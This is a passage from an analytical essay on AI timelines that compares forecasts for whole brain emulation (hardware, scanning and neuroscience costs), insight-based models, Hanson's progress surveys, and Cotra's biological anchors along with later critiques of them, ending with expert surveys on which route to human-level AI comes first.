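| Small molecules inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A billion-dollar project could afford each level about 19 years sooner at the slower rate, or 11 years sooner at the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if detailed electrical models are enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. At the slower rate, a billion dollars would buy enough computing power in 2049, just within that forecast. All these dates are for hardware alone.

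The slower rate has been more accurate so far. In 2022, Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test. At the slower rate, $600 million should have bought that speed in about 2024, and at the faster rate in about 2009.

### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined the prerequisites in a simulation. A Monte Carlo model picks a value for each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread out. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went as follows:

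1. Pick a level of detail, most likely detailed electrical behaviour or a level close to it, and look up the computing power it needs.
2. Pick a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future for computing prices by fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to a random sample of past data. This gives the year when the budget buys enough power.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin.
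5. Add about ten years, give or take ten, for scanning to succeed, and a much more uncertain period for the neuroscience.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

For example, a run with hardware ready in 2051, scanning in 2038 and neuroscience in 2060 would produce an emulation in 2060. The median arrival date across successful runs was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent were before 2040.

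These figures leave out the 20 per cent of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If those runs count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls from 50 to 40 per cent (0.8 × 50). This estimate still assumes that the translation problem has a solution and that a computer can reproduce whatever matters in the brain.

The answer also depends heavily on the computing data, as Sandberg showed by trying alternatives.

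| Forecast of computing prices | Median date | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, newer data | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that under the S-shaped curve, computing prices stop falling permanently after about 2040, and that the model keeps budgets fixed. He found it implausible that artificial computing would remain more expensive than a brain forever. He is probably right, but removing the price floor doesn't necessarily make the forecast date earlier. Sandberg's steady exponential has no floor, yet it gives the latest dates of all because it follows the long-run trend and doesn't reflect the faster progress after 2000.

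Hardware was the last capability to arrive in 56 per cent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The order would affect how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, working emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one. If neuroscience comes last, success could be sudden, and computers might already be cheap enough to run many copies.

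Sandberg left memory out of the model because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. That now looks wrong, since Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits for emulating mammalian brains. The model's larger weakness, which Sandberg acknowledged, is that it mostly combines his own guesses. He had no data for the neuroscience estimates, and he thought that by the time researchers knew what kind of problem they faced, it would be too late for a forecast based on similar problems.

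The 2064 median comes from the 2014 model, whose first version gave 2059. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report contains separate forecasts, which are the hardware dates above and the conclusion about mid-century.

### The price of a wiring map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping every connection in a mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. People would then have to correct software's mistakes in tracing the fibres, which would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

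The Wellcome estimate implies that this correction, called proofreading, would cost $100–300 for each of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Schons puts the present cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, so the estimate seems to assume some improvement. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

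In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. When tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER checks whether the result is plausible. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction would cut the Wellcome figures to roughly $90–260 million for proofreading and $290–560 million for the whole map. Schons likewise expects a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions, although he writes in the same essay that $100 million might be enough.

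Two techniques also make him optimistic. The first, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal size in a polymer like the one in nappies, so researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. It also lets them stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes barely show. The second, from the non-profit laboratory E11 Bio, gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels so that software can distinguish neighbouring neurons.

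Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Some of this saving would be lost in a mouse, because its neurons are much harder to trace. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

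The Wellcome imaging estimate gives a rough idea of the human cost. A microscope's work depends mainly on the volume of tissue, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's:

$200–300 million × 2,400 = $480–720 billion.

A human brain has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so scaling by neurons halves the result. Schons starts from a cheaper mouse map, multiplies its cost by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, suggests that expansion microscopy could cut the cost of scanning to about $4 billion. That would require microscopes that combine the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another, and nobody has built them.

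These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they make different assumptions about future equipment. Multiplying by volume also does not account for how errors build up. A nerve fibre that crosses a human brain passes through many more slices than one that crosses a mouse brain, and a single mistake in tracing it can connect thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. On the other hand, a project that ordered thousands of microscopes would pay less for each.

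### A schedule from fly to human

Schons uses these trends to propose dates and budgets, which he describes as partly guesswork.

| Brain | Likely cost | Date | How far off it might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish larva | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | No separate margin given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20–50 more years |

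The mouse and human dates assume that the small-brain project succeeds. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the cost of that project somewhat higher, in the low hundreds of millions. The LessWrong memo estimates that the world spends tens of millions a year specifically on emulation, so emulating even a fly would take several years of the field's spending.

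Schons's budget for a human emulation is smaller than his $100 billion estimate for a human wiring map at current prices, so he must expect mapping to get much cheaper. His target is also easier than Sandberg and Bostrom's, because he expects the first human model to combine data from many people rather than copy one person.

The LessWrong memo's author does not expect human brain emulation before the mid-2040s unless AGI arrives first. This forecast adds little to the evidence because it is based largely on agreement with Schons. The author thinks Schons may be aiming too low, at a brain whose synapses never change, but Schons lists changes in wiring caused by activity among the requirements for any viable emulation.

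### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

The memo's own contribution is an estimate of the cost of running a human emulation. The author wrote the memo with help from an AI model, which drafted most of the technical appendices, so the calculations are worth checking.

The memo takes its starting point from Zanichelli and colleagues, a model with five electrical compartments per neuron. Nearly all the work is in the synapses:

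170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second of this kind, so the emulation would need about 200,000 of them. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for detailed electrical behaviour was about 700 times higher because they assumed roughly 10,000 compartments per neuron. At the slower rate of progress in computing, that choice alone moves the hardware date by 18 years.

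Much of the work turns out to be unnecessary. The simulation advances in 10,000 steps per second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, and a synapse has little to do until a spike arrives. By updating synapses only when spikes reach them, the memo reduces the arithmetic 10- to 50-fold. The limit is then memory. The state of all the synapses, including what they need in order to learn, takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and each H100 holds 80:

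3,500,000 / 80 ≈ 44,000 processors.

The memo's central estimate is only 20,000 processors, because it assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses. At $2 per processor per hour, this would cost $40,000 an hour. Nobody has shown that a realistic brain simulation would still work after this pruning, and without it the cost is more than $80,000 an hour. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so on the central estimate an hour of its thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. The memo compares this with $200 an hour for an experienced professional.

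This comparison uses today's prices, which suit the memo's main question of whether emulations could help during a transition to AGI that its author expects within five to ten years, but not an emulation that arrives in the mid-2040s. If computing and memory became ten times cheaper each decade, which is slower than either of the rates Sandberg and Bostrom used for processing, the $40,000 would fall to $400 in twenty years. At five times human speed, an hour of thought would then cost $80, less than the professional charges. The memo also estimates that the hardware for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Falling prices would affect that comparison less, because cheaper processors would make AI cheaper too.

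### How earlier forecasts have fared

Few emulation forecasts have reached their target dates, and those that have were too optimistic. In 1989 Merkle expected a complete human wiring map within a few decades, but nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain. In 2009 Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, told a TED audience that researchers could build a human brain within ten years. He later led the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. An expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about conscious machines, cited the project's failure to meet its ambitious goals as a reason to doubt that emulation will come soon. That failure is a good reason to discount promises from people seeking funding, but it is weaker evidence about what a project with better data could do.

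Koene was more careful when MIRI asked him in March 2014 when scientists would emulate a fly. He said that if methods for recording brain activity improved over the next five years as quickly as wiring maps had over the previous five, someone might propose a fly project in five to seven years. The project would take another eight to ten. He concluded that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031 at the earliest.

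In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) thought that emulating an insect was realistic within 20 years, so his forecast remains open until 2038. Researchers have made good progress on wiring, publishing a complete map of a fly's brain in 2024, but not on recording, since they can still film only about 1 per cent of an adult fly's neurons as separate cells. Shiu's model of the fly brain might pass as a very rough draft of an emulation, but it cannot learn.

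Small animals also allow a test of Sandberg's finding that hardware would usually come last. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that modest clusters of computers could already run detailed models of fly and ant brains. Researchers have had the hardware for decades for the worm and for 18 years for the insects, but they still lack the data to set the models' parameters. This suggests that Sandberg's model gave neuroscience too little weight, although data may not come last for a human brain, which needs far more computing power.

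### The biology missing from the budget

Past growth in recording rates suggests when researchers could collect some of the missing data. In the 1980s electrodes could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings per second. Microscopes can now film a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second, so the rate has grown about 12-fold per decade. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion readings per second, and a human brain 17 trillion. If growth continued at the same pace, researchers would reach the mouse rate in the early 2050s and the human rate around 2080. They may never record a whole human brain, however, because light cannot reach most of a large brain. Emulators would then have to infer much of the activity from structure and molecules.

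Nobody knows which molecules a scan would need to show. Current expansion methods can stain four to six kinds of protein in one pass and about 20 in several, and each extra pass adds time and cost. Schons warns that an accurate model might require hundreds of labels. At five per pass, 200 labels would take 40 passes, which would raise the cost of the memo's scan from $4 billion to about $160 billion, assuming the tissue could be made to withstand that many. If researchers discovered after the scan that they had missed an important protein, they would have to start again with another brain.

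Learning is even harder to budget for. To find the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, the memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and preserving them to see what has changed. Each neuron gives only one measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, and 10 billion up to $1 trillion. The memo gives no estimate of how many would be enough. The number needed depends on whether each type of neuron follows a few rules of its own or changes its behaviour according to its neighbours, its chemical surroundings and its history.

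A fly emulation that learned as real flies do would narrow these ranges considerably, because researchers could use it to list what a mouse scan has to record.

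## Forecasts that wait for insights or for brain-sized computers

Forecasters who think a theory of intelligence must come first have to guess how many ideas are missing and how often researchers will have them, whereas emulation forecasters can add up costs. Other forecasters leave both brain maps and theories aside and ask when computers will be powerful enough to do a brain's work.

### An unknown number of missing ideas

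A simple model shows how much it matters that nobody can count the missing ideas. Suppose human-level AI needs k more insights, and they arrive at random, at a steady average rate of r per year. The chance that all of them have arrived within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

If only one insight is missing, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−rt). At one insight a decade, r is 0.1 per year, and the chance of having found the missing insight reaches 50 per cent after 6.9 years. The table gives the waits for other numbers of missing insights at the same rate.

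| Missing insights | 10 per cent chance within | 50 per cent chance within | 90 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 3 | 11 years | 27 years | 53 years |
| 5 | 24 years | 47 years | 80 years |
| 10 | 62 years | 97 years | 142 years |
| Unknown, from 1 to 10 | 10 years | 50 years | 106 years |

The last row is for a forecaster who thinks every number from one to ten is equally likely. Starting from 2026, that forecaster should assign a 10 per cent chance to human-level AI arriving by 2036 and a 10 per cent chance to it still not having arrived in 2132. So believing that theory must come first doesn't commit anyone to an early or a late date.

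The rate of insights is as uncertain as the number needed. Deutsch suggested that a single idea might be missing, which seems to put him in the top row, but he also thought that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. At one insight a decade, the chance of sixty years without any is e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, so his view of the record suggests a much lower rate. At one insight every sixty years, the median wait for his one idea would be 42 years.

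The model is also memoryless, so if three insights are missing and none arrives for ten years, the median remaining wait is still 27 years. A forecaster could therefore have reasonably said "about 27 years" in 1990, 2000 and 2010, although a long enough period without one would be a reason to lower the assumed rate of insights.

### Why there may be no warning

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that, because of this kind of uncertainty, AGI will have no fire alarm, meaning no event beforehand that everyone accepts as a sign that it is close.

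Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

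Even inventors may not see their own inventions coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He wrote that after the next breakthrough in AI, people still won't know how many more they need.

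He once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences in which you need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 per cent of them right, and the panellist doubted that they would reach 80 or 90. Within months, a paper reported up to 70 per cent.

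Yudkowsky concedes that Wright and Fermi are selected examples, since many people have correctly predicted that an invention was fifty years away. His argument shows that such predictions are weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think AGI is near. The argument is strongest for the theory-first route, where the last step might be an idea known to a few people in one laboratory. With trained networks, researchers can at least track benchmark scores, but people disagree about what the scores mean, and Yudkowsky expected that any sign short of AGI itself would be open to argument.

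### Asking researchers how far they have come

Robin Hanson tried to estimate a timeline by asking researchers about past progress. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he spoke at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, his old specialty. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences as true and 8 per cent as describing an important event.

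In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that his subfield had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017 he put the same question to experts he met at workshops and talks, about 15 in all. He asked them to judge their subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't choose only the areas that had since done well.

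Melanie Mitchell put the figure at 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie at 20 per cent for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar at less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said that constraint satisfaction programs, which solve problems such as timetabling, had already matched people twenty years earlier.

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same pace, the years remaining are

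20/f − 20.

This leaves 380 years for an answer of 5 per cent, 180 for 10 per cent and 80 for 20 per cent. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this arithmetic to all the answers and gets a median date of 2392.

In 2016, machine learning researchers answered much the same question in a larger survey. Extrapolating from 107 answers, AI Impacts got a median of 2056. Answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 2162, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 2044. Two-thirds of all respondents said progress was speeding up.

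Acceleration could explain much of this difference, even if everyone reports past progress accurately. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in fifteen years, then another 15 per cent in the next five. Someone who was there for all twenty years reports 20 per cent, which leaves 80 years at the same average rate. Someone who joined for the last five years saw it cover 15 of the remaining 95 points, or about 16 per cent, which leaves about 27 years at that rate.

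The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. To say that a field is 5 per cent of the way to human level, you have to know what the other 95 per cent consists of, and not knowing that amounts to not knowing k. AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but it could arrive earlier or later.

The extrapolation has been least accurate for language. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied human-level ability in 2093, and the 10 per cent that Kautz gave for language in 2016 implied 2196. Within ten years of both answers, language models could hold conversations on almost any subject. They still fall short of people at some tasks, but anyone extrapolating from Kautz's percentage would have missed most of this progress. His report of a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years turned out to be more informative. Dollar's low figure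 for robotic grasping has held up better, since AI still handles the physical world badly.

Hanson's method also assumes each subfield has its own distance to cover. But trained networks improved translation, question answering and programming together, because the same kind of network could learn all of them.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec instead estimated how much computing it would take to do the retina's work, since scientists understood the retina better than any other part of the brain, and scaled this up to the whole brain. The result was 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI around then. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

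Moravec had moved his date to 2040 by 1999, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also based their forecasts on the brain's operations per second, and both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He was too optimistic about prices. Nvidia's H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, even at the lowest precision that AI uses.

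Compute anchors are estimates, based on biology, of the computing power AI needs. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. But training a network takes far more computation than running it for a few seconds, and an untrained network does nothing intelligent, even on a fast computer.

### How an anchor becomes a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

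One of her anchors was the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and training GPT-4, which did not reach human level, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. So the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime is not enough with the methods OpenAI used. Cotra based her highest estimate on the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

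Between these extremes she considered training a network about as capable as the brain. The cost is then

operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples.

Suppose the network is a hundred times less efficient than the brain, which on Carlsmith's estimate means it needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that it learns from 10¹³ examples. If each example takes one second, training requires 10³⁰ operations. If each takes a day, because the network has to learn to plan over a day, the total is about 10³⁵. If each takes a year, the total is 3 × 10³⁷.

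The factor for inefficiency was largely guesswork. Cotra thought the algorithms of 2020 might be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously in that time.

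To get a date, a forecaster compares the requirement R with the computing power C that the largest project uses now:

years to wait = log(R/C) / log(g)

where g is the yearly growth in effective computing power. It is the product of the growth in spending, the growth in operations per dollar, and algorithmic progress, which lets each operation achieve more. From 10²³ to 10³⁵ is twelve factors of ten. If g is 2.5, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(2.5), or about 30 years, so a forecast made in 2020 gives 2050.

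Because growth is exponential, large errors in the requirement R have a modest effect on the forecast date. If R is a hundred times too low, the date moves by five years, whereas changing g from 2.5 to 5 moves it by 13 years.

Cotra's actual model spread probability over several anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she also reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

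### Whether a brain can constrain a different machine

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the whole method in a dialogue between himself and invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution builds minds very differently from the way AI researchers would.

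Yudkowsky compares Moravec's forecast to predicting AI from electricity use. Nobody thinks AGI should have arrived when computers could draw 20 watts, the power a brain uses. People see that this comparison is silly because they know roughly how brains and computers use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they would find Moravec's comparison equally silly if they knew as much about how each uses computation. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another, and some tasks that take neurons a lot of computation take a chip very little.

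This is a good reason to doubt that AI needs as much computing power as a brain, but a weaker reason to ignore the brain altogether. It is especially weak for trained networks, which also consist of many simple units with adjustable connections. Yudkowsky did not expect that resemblance to last. He thought that if AGI arrived around 2040, its makers would be using a method nobody yet knew.

He also cited the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median of about 2050 fitted the joke. But the joke is a weak argument, because under the random-insights model a reasonable forecast can stay the same distance away for decades.

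Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned Cotra's report, defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He mainly argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. If somebody could build transformative AI by training an enormous network, then by the time this became affordable, somebody would probably have done it that way or found a cheaper way. Cotra's figures therefore give a soft upper limit on the date and allow for new methods. She had written that her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI by 2075, because people would have had time to find another way to build it.

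He also thought Moravec had done rather well. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 will be off by a few decades at most, which is good for a technology that nobody knew how to build at the time. The method also allowed estimates other than thirty years. Karnofsky's own median was forty years, while some people who used the same report expected AI in fifteen or less.

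The bound holds only if an enormous trained network would work. Yudkowsky called this assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version was probably true. Yudkowsky suspected that a larger copy of GPT-3 would not get far beyond GPT-3's level. Trained networks have since gone much further, which favours Karnofsky. But developers also added reinforcement learning and other methods, so this wasn't quite the test Yudkowsky described.

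Karnofsky's defence treats Cotra's median as an upper limit. The arrival of AI in 2032 wouldn't refute such a limit, but the limit would have been little help to anyone planning for 2032. Cotra herself treated the median as a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons to expect AI earlier and later than her model predicted roughly cancelled out.

### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 forecasters could check several of Cotra's inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. She had left out growth in the length of training runs, but her serious error was to estimate algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI later measured it at about 200 per cent, which means the computing power needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year.

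Cotra had warned that this was her weakest input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 program called AlexNet with 44 times less computing. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Alexander explains that she should have adjusted in the other direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the best savings, and progress at the frontier was faster.

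The simple formula shows how much this mattered. The first row of the table uses the 2.5-fold growth that *Takeoff speeds update* gives for Tom Davidson's later extension of Cotra's model. Every row starts in 2020 and has twelve factors of ten to cover.

| Assumption | Growth in computing | Algorithmic progress | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecasts | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2050 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 2044 |
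| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 1.9-fold | 3-fold | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's rates for both | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2032 |

The choice of algorithmic rate accounts for 14 of the 18 years between the first and last rows. Errors in a yearly rate compound, so a forecaster who assumes 1.3-fold progress when the true rate is 3-fold will be off by a factor of about 4,300 after ten years. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model and got a date of 2030.

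Alexander considers Cotra's 2050s date no longer plausible and says 2030 matches current opinion. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't confirm the corrected date, and nobody will know how accurate it is until human-level AI arrives or fails to arrive by then. The forecast's inputs are easier to judge because Epoch AI could measure them.

Some critics had seen the problem early. A blogger known as nostalgebraist noted that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress and objected that the model used single values for its most important inputs. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic progress, she would probably have given dates around 2030 more than a 10 per cent chance. Yudkowsky had also questioned this input. He found it absurd to suppose, as Cotra's rate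 implied, that someone with the methods of 2006 and about 8 to 16 times the computing power should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016.

The anchors themselves mattered less. METR's results have ruled out the idea that learning tasks a few seconds long would be enough, since models can already do most of them. Alexander also doubts that AI needs to learn year-long tasks, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. Removing the extreme anchors hardly changes Cotra's median, because the high and low ones cancel out.

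*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that this cancellation doesn't justify the forecast. If an economist gives a 10 per cent chance that the world's economy will end next year and a 10 per cent chance that aliens will enrich everyone, nobody should trust the sensible-looking forecast in the middle. The essay is right that averaging can't rescue a bad method, but the middle anchor can be judged on its own, and it gives nearly the same date without the estimate based on nematodes.

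The two essays also disagree about whether a change of method has already occurred. Since 2024 developers have improved models by letting them reason for longer before answering. Alexander thinks this change is too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. The reply argues that longer reasoning explains much of the recent speed-up, because GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, training computation alone is becoming a worse measure of a model's capability.

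### Understanding as a rate of progress

These forecasters took one or two numbers from biology but expected engineers to build something other than a copy of a brain, so their forecasts didn't depend on brain scans. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is a ten-millionth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation with detailed electrical behaviour would require, because matching a brain's abilities may take far less computing than simulating how it works.

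Forecasters who used compute anchors did not make their dates depend on a theory of intelligence either. They assumed that once computing power was plentiful, engineers would find a way to use it, largely by trial and error. In Cotra's model, better understanding appears only as algorithmic progress, which steadily reduces the computing power needed. Compute anchors therefore fit the trained-network route better than emulation or a theory of intelligence.

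A steady rate is a reasonable assumption if progress consists of many small improvements. In the random-insights model, if insights arrive at an average rate of r a year, the average wait for k insights is k/r years, with a standard deviation of √k/r years. A hundred small improvements arriving at ten a year take 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of one year. A single large insight, arriving at a rate of one a decade, also takes 10 years on average, but with a standard deviation of 10 years.

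If Byrnes or LeCun is right that trained networks lack an important principle, the compute date is only when the hardware will be ready. If that is 2032, and one such principle was still missing in 2026, then at an average of one insight a decade, the chance that someone finds it by 2032 is 45 per cent.

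## Which route comes first: expert surveys and race models

We can't tell which route will come first from a date for only one of them. Emulation has time to catch up if trained networks lack a principle that nobody finds for thirty years, but probably not if they lack nothing important. Researchers have often asked experts when human-level AI will arrive, but rarely how people will build it.

### What 170 respondents chose

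Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that covered both questions. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 answers. The table gives some of the results.

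| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9 per cent |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0 per cent |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0 per cent |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6 per cent |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3 per cent |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5 per cent |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5 per cent |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0 per cent |
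| No method will ever contribute | 17.8 per cent |

The 29 per cent for emulation is the share of respondents who ticked it, not the probability that emulation will come first. The shares for all 17 answers add up to about 474 per cent, so the average respondent ticked between four and five. Someone who thought brain scans would help a little, after advances in several other fields, could also have ticked emulation.

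Support for emulation also came mostly from one group. Müller and Bostrom surveyed attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. In the AGI group, about 33 of the 72 respondents (46 per cent) chose emulation, making up two-thirds of everyone who chose it. The AGI group had just attended meetings in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 report on emulation, so its members were probably more familiar with the idea than most AI researchers.

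None of the 29 highly cited researchers who replied chose emulation. If 10 per cent of such researchers favoured it, a random sample of 29 would still include no supporters about 5 per cent of the time, so the result suggests that support was low but doesn't show that it was zero. Few respondents were experts on brains. PT-AI, the website of the first of these conferences, lists 107 computer scientists among the respondents and three people from biology, physiology or neuroscience.

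The answers are also inconsistent. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two said the probability of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 10 per cent. Perhaps some of the others meant that no single method would be enough.

Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave for human-level AI. Those who expected emulation to help did not give noticeably earlier or later dates than those who chose cognitive science, but with so few respondents, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

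They also published the results of a poll of the audience at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, taken with wireless voting devices. Of 89 people, 49 per cent thought that within 50 years we would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. But only 19 per cent of 123 people thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years. If people understood thought well enough to simulate it, a simulation should follow soon after. The gap may partly reflect who voted on each question, and simulating "every aspect" is a stricter requirement. A small change in wording can make the same audience look optimistic or pessimistic about a theory-based route.

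### A workshop estimate of 85 per cent

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. According to the workshop's report, participants estimated an 85 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before whole brain emulation.

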